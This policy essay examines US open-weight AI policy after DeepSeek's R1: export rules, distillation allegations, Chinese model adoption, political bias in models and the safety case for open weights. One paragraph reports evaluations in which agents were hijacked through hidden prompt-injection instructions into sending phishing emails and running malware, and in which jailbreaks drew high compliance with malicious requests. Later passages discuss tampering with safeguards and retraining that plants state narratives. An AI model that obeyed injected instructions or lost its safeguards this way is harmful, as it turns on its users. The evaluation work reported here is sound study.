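In 2024 NTIA assumed that America was ahead, writing that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including "countries of concern". A developer in such a country could adapt an American model, spend the savings on better products, and learn from the model's design. Leading laboratories had already built models on the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2. The country's army could run a copy on its own machines, where no American company could see what it was doing.

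NTIA used much the same premise to argue for openness, expecting free American models to draw other countries away from rivals' models. Building on an American model therefore counted as a risk only when a rival did it, and otherwise as a benefit. NTIA did not consider that a rival building on American models would also come to depend on American releases.

NTIA called the marginal risk to military and intelligence research "unknown". It also pointed out that the state-backed hackers OpenAI had caught were using closed models, so adversaries might use those even when open ones were available.

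Evidence of military use emerged a few months later. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on ChatBIT, a tool six Chinese researchers had built from an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some worked at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The team had fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese aviation company described using Llama 2 for airborne electronic warfare.

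These papers show that Chinese military researchers used American weights, but not that they gained much from them. The ChatBIT team used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean". The researchers didn't explain how they had measured the tool's performance or say whether anyone was using it. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, though it could do little to enforce them. In the same month, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies use its models.

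The Biden administration's response left open weights unrestricted. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, it announced export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of the most powerful closed models, initially those trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes exemptions for all open-weight models and for any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption presumably exists because there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download.

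The bureau judged that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks", in a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. "Currently" left room for later controls, as NTIA's "at this time" had. In a fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". OpenAI used nearly the same phrase two months later in its submission to the Trump administration. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the export rule as defunct.

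### What DeepSeek released and how Washington reacted

R1 is a reasoning model, which does extra computation to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek published its weights, so anyone could build on it, as the law firm McGuireWoods noted. The company put the cost of training at under $6 million, a fraction of what its American competitors had spent. But Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, wrote that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and that some people suspected DeepSeek had better chips than it admitted.

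On January 27, about a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of the company's value, according to Kahn's *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025). Investors feared that developers could now build leading models with fewer or less advanced chips, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake up call* (2025). A closed Chinese model with the same performance and training cost might have caused a similar fall, so the losses are weak evidence of how investors regarded open weights.

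Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call" that day, but also thought cheaper training was good. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, argued that DeepSeek's success vindicated the repeal of Biden's AI order. He believed the order had held American companies back while China imposed no similar limits. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. In the remarks Meyer reported, neither Trump nor Sacks mentioned open weights.

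Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators on January 29 that "Meta's open platform let DeepSeek rely on it", Asia Times reported. He accused DeepSeek of theft, saying "they stole things, they broke in", according to The Washington Times (2025). He also said the company had found ways around the controls on Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025).

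On the same day, Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI imports from China and AI exports to China. Taken literally, an export ban would be hard to reconcile with publishing weights that anyone in China can download. The bill had no cosponsors when Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) described it.

Five days later, Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick and blamed only chip exports. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure", saying a loophole had let Chinese companies stockpile Nvidia's H800 chips for more than a year (Warren and Hawley, 2025). They asked him to strengthen Biden's January rule but did not ask him to remove its exemption for open weights.

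### Three conclusions from one release

People drew three different conclusions about American open weights from DeepSeek's success. Each depends on premises that the release itself did not establish.

Lutnick's remark about Meta leads most directly to the argument that American openness helped China, so the government should restrict it. This argument assumes that DeepSeek gained a good deal from American weights and that withholding future ones would slow China down. Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work drew on "widely available models" gives some support to the first assumption. But Lutnick also blamed chips and theft, which restricting open weights would not address.

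R1 weakened the second premise. NTIA had worried about American open models because they were better than most of what other countries had. Once Chinese developers could make models that rivaled leading American ones, they and the Chinese military had less need of Llama. According to IANS, a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required bidders to integrate DeepSeek. Officials planning another military project asked for four Chinese companies' models on an isolated network. Two years after the ChatBIT researchers used an American model, the army could choose among several Chinese ones.

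**Strong Chinese weights are already public, so an American restriction would achieve little.** The AI reporter Tony Peng made a more general version of this argument, that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes Peng's argument but rejects it, and calls for a ban on dangerous models that fail a safety review.

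This argument applies the marginal-risk test to countries, and it works only up to a certain level of capability. Suppose the best Chinese open model is as good as the best American closed model was six months ago. If an American company publishes a model of that quality, Chinese developers gain almost nothing. If it publishes its newest model, they gain up to six months of progress. The real gap is uncertain and varies by task. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models of any origin trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, and DeepSeek then narrowed the gap, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*.

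The argument also requires Chinese developers to keep publishing their models. If Beijing limited foreign access to the country's best models, as it has reportedly considered doing, American restrictions on newer models would matter more to users outside China and less to Chinese companies, which could presumably still use the Chinese models.

Some argue that America must release more open models because China is winning users, but American releases may not win those users back. Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese open models have many users, in the United States and elsewhere. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* quotes Airbnb's reason for relying on Alibaba's Qwen, which was that it was "fast and cheap". A company that chooses on those grounds will switch to an American open model only if it is about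 as good and as cheap, and leaving developers free to publish such a model doesn't give them a reason to pay for building it.

The third conclusion prevailed in the White House. In July 2025 the administration backed open models on the grounds that they could become global standards, an approach Semafor described as "more the merrier" for advancing AI on American terms. The second conclusion supports this position by countering the objection that American weights would give too much away. The first survives mainly in other forms, as officials and lawmakers who worry about helping China now concentrate on chips, the copying of closed models and American companies' use of Chinese models.

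### Separating DeepSeek's effect from the administration's

DeepSeek released R1 in the week Trump took office, so the effect of the release is hard to separate from the effect of the change of administration. But all three lines of argument had precedents in the Biden administration.

| Argument | Before January 20, 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Openness helps China | NTIA, July 2024: open weights could "undercut the aims of U.S. chip controls" | Lutnick, January 2025: DeepSeek relied on Meta's open platform |
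| Restriction achieves little once strong weights are public | Bureau of Industry and Security, January 13, 2025: no controls on closed models weaker than the best open one | Peng: a ban would stop only legitimate American users |
| American releases win users | NTIA, July 2024: free American models could draw developing countries away from rivals' | White House, July 2025: American open models could become global standards |

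The bureau's rule is the least obvious precedent. Its announcement did not limit the comparison to American open models, so a strong Chinese release could have freed some American closed models from export controls. Biden's officials had thus allowed for a release like R1 in their export policy a week before it came out.

Trump made American "dominance" the aim of AI policy on January 23, four days before the market fell, and Meyer described the administration as apparently blindsided by the fall. DeepSeek therefore probably had little influence on the aim. But the aim did not settle whether open weights would serve dominance or undermine it, and Lutnick's remarks on January 29 suggested they would undermine it. The White House endorsed open models only in July, after officials had had six months to see how widely people were using DeepSeek's.

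Warren's letter shows that alarm about DeepSeek extended beyond the new administration. Most likely, Trump supplied the goal of dominance and DeepSeek made open models look important to achieving it. A Democratic administration would have faced much the same pressure, and Democratic officials were already talking about American rails.

Some in Trump's party still had doubts about openness after DeepSeek's release. On August 1, 2025, nine days after the Action Plan came out, Senator Young's office (2025) wrote to Lutnick about DeepSeek's open-source model, citing press reports that the model provided information on bioweapons and aided China's military. By then the worry had shifted from what American open models had done for China to what a Chinese one could do.

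### The distillation dispute

Lutnick's charge of theft became more specific over the next two years and now centers on distillation. In distillation, a developer might send a closed model a million questions, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the original's abilities without access to the original's weights. Developers often distill their own models, for instance to make a smaller and cheaper version. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly distill American models without permission.

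In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of stealing intellectual property from leading American AI companies. The committee repeated the accusation in a letter to Lutnick the following January (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In April 2026, it opened an inquiry into Chinese models with the Homeland Security Committee, and the two chairmen cited concern about "unauthorized model distillation" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In their final report that November, they wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect American models' answers.

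The chairmen also claimed that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Fraudulent accounts are good evidence of copying, but they do not show how much the copying contributed. Measuring that would require estimating how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Nvidia, which admittedly sells chips to both sides, called DeepSeek's work "an excellent AI advancement".

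Even if the larger claim is true, it supports better screening of customers and penalties for those who cheat, not restrictions on American open weights. The alleged victims kept their weights private, and Chinese developers learned from their models anyway. The claim also suggests that Chinese open models might fall further behind if American companies could stop the copying, which would make the argument from China's lead in open models less urgent.

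Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over copying in July 2026. That September, he told Congress that Chinese firms distill from American closed models and that developing more open-source AI in America is key to pushing back, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. More American open models would make distillation easier, since nobody needs an account to question a model running on their own computer. But they would also give customers an alternative to the models that Chinese developers allegedly made by copying. Bessent's position is consistent if American companies keep their best models closed and publish others that are good enough to compete.

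### The argument from dependence

The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were also worried about American companies' growing use of Chinese open models. They wrote to Anysphere that software across the American economy, government and defense industry might "come to depend on models" developed by laboratories linked to the People's Republic of China, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. Conversely, the White House hopes that foreigners will build on American models.

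The committees investigated for seven months and published their report on November 20, 2026. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and reviewed some internal evaluations of Chinese models. They received classified briefings, met privately with agencies, companies and academics, and consulted developers of frontier AI, some of which compete with Chinese open models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees called their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases can show how companies come to rely on Chinese models, but they can't establish how common that reliance is.

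According to IANS, Airbnb used Qwen models to run an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on a Chinese base model.

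The chairmen compared this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that it threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argued that the danger is greater with AI, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without anyone knowing where it came from.

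They are right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower, but it is often easier to replace. A carrier has to send people to each tower, whereas a company with flexible software can switch models remotely. DoorDash's estimates suggest that only a deeply embedded model takes months to replace. If that is typical, the chairmen's proposal to list the models in each product would deal with much of the problem.

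The chairmen also argued that Beijing intends to create dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee cited researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It added that leading Chinese developers were losing a lot of money and relying on state funds and subsidized computing to keep operating. A subsidized company can ordinarily raise its prices once its competitors have left the market, but an open-weight developer can do that only with future models. China's strategy would therefore work best on companies that always need the newest version.

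In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts instead called the lawmakers' actions politically driven and warned that they would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible whatever the lawmakers' motives. The chairmen had acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customization.

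This is why the chairmen recommended building an American open-weight AI initiative as well as barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that both are among their 12 recommendations. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that the report mattered because it identified the risks of America failing to compete seriously in cheap open models.

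Lawmakers had already taken up the idea in early September, when they advanced a bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Publicizing the risks could help companies that do not know them, but it would do little for those that have weighed them and still find the Chinese model a better buy.

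The arguments about Chinese and American models both depend on how hard it is for users to switch away from a free model. If switching is as hard as the chairmen fear, American open models could bring the United States much of the influence the White House wants. If most companies can switch as easily as DoorDash said it could, Chinese models threaten American independence less, but American models would also do less to secure lasting influence abroad.

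## American values and global standards

Chinese open models may spread the Chinese government's politics as well as useful software. The White House had this in mind when it called for "leading open models founded on American values". It made the case in three sentences and left most of the premises unstated. Spelled out, the argument has five:

1. Some open models will become standards that people in many countries build on.
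2. A model carries its makers' values.
3. Those values persist after other people modify the model.
4. If American companies release good open models, people will use them instead of Chinese ones.
5. The United States gains more from this than its rivals gain from having the same models.

A country could benefit from supplying the world's default model even if the model had no politics, so the argument about standards can succeed without the one about values. The argument about values depends on the one about standards, however, because a model's values have little influence abroad if few foreigners use it.

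### What "American values" means

The White House did not define "American values". The best guide is the plan's section on free speech, just before the one on open models. There, in the text on AGORA, the White House wanted AI systems built "with freedom of speech and expression in mind", and wanted the government to buy AI that reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas". Later in the plan, it accused international bodies of promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Trump's order on "woke AI" applied similar ideas to federal purchases. American values here seem to mean free speech and freedom from ideology imposed by foreign governments or American developers.

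In 2024 NTIA wrote about democratic values and human rights, which concern what people do with AI as well as what a model says. A model that described the 1989 Tiananmen massacre frankly and also helped the police track dissidents would satisfy the 2025 idea of free speech but not the 2024 idea of human rights. The White House objected to Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance, but did not connect that objection to open models.

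The argument about standards survived almost unchanged, since NTIA already expected widely used American models to help the United States set global norms. The argument about values still favors American open models, but it is now based on a different view of which values they should spread.

The newer account is hard to apply because someone has to decide which answers are ideological. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects called evaluating Chinese and American values "a slippery slope" and said it would soon get mixed up with the dispute over "woke AI". Checking whether a model repeats a particular government's positions is easier, and the White House asked CAISI to do this with Chinese models.

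### Whether models carry their makers' values

CAISI published its first such evaluation on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 sets of tasks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

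That ratio does not show how often a user would meet such a narrative, since four times a small number may still be small. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions and reported actual rates in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. If those results are typical, the people the White House hopes to win over in Latin America and the Middle East would seldom notice the party's influence.

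CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some models stopped discussing the country they were asked about and recited China's official positions instead.

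The best evidence that Chinese rules play a part comes from two academic studies. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese models were simply worse. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was also the only one released before August 2023, when China began requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

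Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied only the setting of each request, placing it in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help people organize than to help them express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Researchers have found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses calls to assemble. General caution is unlikely to explain these refusals.

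It is less clear that American models carry American values. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that this happened in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The likely cause is Chinese state media in the training data. Osmonbekov also described tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer criticizing Donald Trump that the board requested, but refused all five criticizing Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia.

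Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found that an open model from the American company Nvidia affirmed Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when asked in the simplified characters used in mainland China. The model rejected the same statement in English and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

Models reflect their training data as well as their makers' intentions, and no developer fully controls the content of hundreds of millions of web pages. Chinese law also restricts what Chinese developers' models may say. The US has no equivalent law, so an American model will be "founded on American values" only if its developer works to make it so. Outside federal purchasing, the White House did not ask developers to do this.

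Politics was also a small part of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. It tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) by hiding instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

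For a company that lets an agent read its email, these results matter far more than the model's answers about Taiwan. But they reflect the quality of DeepSeek's security training, which DeepSeek could improve without changing its politics. Three of the four American models were closed, so the evaluation is more useful for choosing between DeepSeek and the leading closed services than for choosing between Chinese and American open models.

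### Whether the values survive modification

The American search company Perplexity has already tried to remove Chinese censorship from an open model. It trained DeepSeek's R1 further and released the result as *R1 1776*, a name that alludes to American independence. On the model's page, the company reports that it removed the censorship while keeping the model's reasoning ability. It checked this with more than 1,000 examples in several languages.

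Some restrictions disappear without retraining because they are not in the model's weights. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of 200 requests for claims critical of China before they reached its Kimi K3 model. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on another company's servers avoids that filter. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the weights remain wherever the model is run. These restrictions may also spread to other models. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied censorship in R1 and in smaller models distilled from it. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the distilled models inherited the censorship, so a developer can acquire it without wanting it.

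Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily change its opinions. Ko tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. It discussed the events of 1989 freely but still said that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic. A few sentences of standing instructions brought its answers close to Taiwan's official position. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, used Taiwan's official position as the reference point, so the scores measure agreement with Taipei rather than neutrality.

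American values in a model are no more durable than Chinese ones. The *Nature* study further trained Meta's Llama 2 on just 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic. An authoritarian government can therefore retrain an American model at little cost, just as Perplexity retrained a Chinese one.

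This leaves the premise true mainly of people who use a model unmodified or modify it for some unrelated purpose. There are probably many of them. A company that adapts Qwen to write software has no reason to correct its answers about Taiwan, but its customers also have little reason to ask about Taiwan. The White House expected open models to become standards in "some areas of business" and in academic research, and in much of that work political questions will never come up. But if a political scientist used a Chinese model to label news reports about protests in China, its bias could distort the results without anyone noticing. Schools, news services and general-purpose chatbots would also spread a model's political bias much further than coding tools do.

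### Which open models the world uses

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest count of open-model use. It tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and assigns each to a region by its developer's headquarters. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, but the underlying download counts are public.

| Region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
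|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China overtook the United States in late July 2025, almost exactly when the White House published its plan. By February 2026, 70% of new derivatives (adapted versions of existing models) were based on Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69%.

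Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated software fetches the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it. But Lambert and Brand found the same trend in derivative models and in OpenRouter traffic, so the Chinese lead is unlikely to be an artifact of counting downloads.

Probably none of these models is a lasting standard. Europe led first, thanks to Mistral, and accounted for 58% of new derivatives at its peak. Meta's Llama then took over and reached 44% in August 2024, before falling to 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37% to zero in seven months. The leading model has changed twice in about two years, which suggests that developers don't find it very hard to switch. If so, Qwen could be displaced too, but an American successor might not last either.

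*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used language models in the research itself. The most informative are those that used only one model family, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these articles used an open-weight family, and Qwen alone accounted for 22%. OpenAI's GPT models, which are mostly closed, also accounted for 44%.

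Qwen's popularity comes largely from researchers with ties to China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimated how often researchers chose each kind of open model in 2026:

| Authors | Chinese open models | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| At Chinese institutions | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers without ties to China still chose other open models twice as often as Chinese ones. In science, at least, there seem to be two partly separate groups of users rather than one global standard. American developers have fewer researchers to win back than the download totals suggest, but may find it hard to win over those in China.

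### American releases since the plan

There is good evidence that people will use American open models if companies release strong ones. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of the tenth most-downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after release, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had about 20 times as many. By May 2026 people had downloaded it 38 million times, six times as often as any other model in its size class. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also started very strongly. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than a twentieth of the downloads gpt-oss had at the same age.

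A few popular releases have not closed the gap. In February 2026, people downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than twice the combined total for the next eight developers. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models that run on cheap hardware, and Alibaba releases new versions in many sizes. An American company would probably have to do the same for years, without being paid for most of the use. Downloads of gpt-oss also do not show that its users would otherwise have chosen a Chinese model, since some may have switched from Llama.

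Amazon made the latest attempt on December 1, 2026, when it released the weights of Ergo, a model for writing software and running agents. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo beat every other American open model on all seven coding tests it used. Ergo also beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model in the comparison, on Amazon's three private coding tests, but on only one of the four public ones. On one of the private tests, Ergo was also 50% faster than Kimi and cost $1.41 per task, compared with $1.58 for Kimi.

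Less than two weeks earlier, the House committees investigating Chinese models had found that no American open model could compete on price and performance. Ergo may be the first exception, at least for writing software, but it is too new for useful data on adoption. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presented the release as part of the race with China. Amazon emphasized speed, cost and customers' control over their own AI, the same reasons companies give for choosing Chinese models.

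American companies cannot count on being cheaper. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, which is closed. By May 2026 the price advantage had mostly reversed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven tests, although CAISI judged it about eight months behind the best American models.

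### What the United States would gain, and what other countries want

Nobody seems to have measured whether the United States gains more from releasing open models than its rivals do. The direct income is small, since a foreign company can run an American open model for free on its own computers. The White House hoped to earn more by exporting American AI as a package of "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards". In that plan, the free model helps sell the chips and cloud services. But Chinese open models can run on American chips too, so some of those sales don't depend on whose model the customer uses.

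A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. The White House wrote that American exports would keep rivals from making allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". For that purpose, American models only have to be good enough that no ally needs a Chinese one. They do not have to dominate or spread any values. Rivals would also gain little from a model like Ergo, which is roughly level with what Chinese developers already publish.

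Allies may see the choice differently. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that Chinese open models attract countries worried about their sovereignty, because those countries can control and inspect the models without signing a contract with an American provider. It exaggerated when it wrote that American companies had until then kept their technology locked up, since Meta had been publishing Llama for two years. But its explanation should apply equally to American open models, and Chatham House thought the new policy might help countries such as Britain build their own AI industries on them.

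It expressed more concern about the export packages, which it said would make American AI "both the foundation and the garden walls of the global digital economy". It noted that the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil had already begun trying to reduce their dependence on both American and Chinese technology. Such governments find an open model attractive on its own, but less so when it is tied to American hardware and services.

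Some countries may also dislike the values in American models. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, which American law protects as free speech. With an open model, the German government could change how the model handles the subject and keep everything else. That makes American open models easier for other countries to accept, but it also limits American influence, because a government that chooses Ergo can run and alter it without permission from Amazon or Washington.

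## The claim that open weights make AI safer

Some advocates argue that publishing a model's weights is itself a safety measure. If outsiders can study, adapt and check a model, they may find faults its developer missed and build protections the developer would not have built. The White House left this argument out of its 2025 case for open models, and technology companies revived it a year later.

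Open weights have clearly helped safety research, which supports part of the claim that they make AI safer. It is much less certain that they help defenders more than attackers, and nobody has found a reliable way to make safeguards last once the weights are public.

### From NTIA's report to the 2026 letter

NTIA said open weights could protect the public through outside research, cyber defense and independent audits. Outsiders could both study and repair models. The maker of an online therapy chatbot, for example, could add filters for harmful advice that the developer of a general-purpose model might not think of. Security teams could fine-tune an open model to detect threats, as the makers of Security-BERT had done, and use it without sending sensitive data to another company. Audits would help developers improve their next models and help the public prepare for harms.

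NTIA qualified all three arguments. Experiments on open models can reveal new ways to attack closed models, because the two share some properties. Many developers do their most effective cyber defense research internally. Auditors need more than the weights for a thorough examination, though they can't do most useful tests without them.

The Action Plan covers all three activities without connecting any of them to open weights, and its proposals are compatible with keeping every powerful model closed. In the text on AGORA, the White House proposed a research program on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It called AI systems "excellent defensive tools" for the owners of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little money, and proposed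 a center for sharing information about threats. For testing, it relied mostly on government agencies working with developers and researchers.

In the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published, the signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. NTIA had already raised both ideas. It wrote that defenders need lawful access to models with offensive abilities to imitate attackers accurately, and it worried about one dominant model's flaws spreading to many products. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open models over safety concerns, which would explain why the safety argument returned.

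A single point of failure can be the provider or the model itself. If a closed provider's service breaks down, its customers may have nowhere to go, whereas customers of an open model can move to another host. But changing hosts does not help with a flaw in the model, because every host runs the same weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that when many applications depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Openness does not guarantee variety, since most new adapted models are already based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

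The signatories also pointed out that closed models can be breached. That is a reason to doubt that closed models are safe, but hardly a reason to think open models are safer, because stolen weights posted online would be much like an open release.

### What outside researchers have found

The argument that open weights help safety research has the best evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues note that R1 also showed that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model's safeguards are weak.

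Some experiments require researchers to change a model's weights. *TamperBench* (2026) tested how well the safeguards of 21 open-weight models held up against nine kinds of tampering. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch to see whether leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data would make a model harder to misuse. They used Meta's open-weight Llama to help find the text to leave out, and released their own models so that others could continue the work. They also needed training data they could inspect and change, which most open-weight releases do not provide.

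However, both studies are largely about a problem that open weights create. If developers kept all weights private, tamper-resistant safeguards would matter much less, although stolen weights would still be a concern. Research on how models reason and why they fail is a clearer benefit of open weights, because it can improve closed models too.

Developers could get some of this benefit by giving vetted researchers private access to the weights. Tse and colleagues think this would preserve much of the outside scrutiny that openness allows. But the developer would choose the researchers and could turn away its critics.

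Audits improve safety only if someone can act on the results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators without access to the weights found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to correct the problem for everyone who used its service by restoring the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

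Outside audits of open models are still valuable, partly because developers leave much untested. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before release. Outsiders can run such tests on the other models, warn users and press their developers to do better next time.

### The comparison with open-source software

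The 2026 letter says open-source software had shown "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison holds for finding faults. When anyone can examine a program or model, people with different skills look at it, and the company that made it cannot decide which questions they ask.

The argument is weaker for fixing faults. A programmer who finds a fault in open-source software can usually identify the lines of code responsible, rewrite them and ask others to check the change. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. Researchers can retrain a model until it stops misbehaving and passes every test, but the underlying ability may remain. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study that found further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

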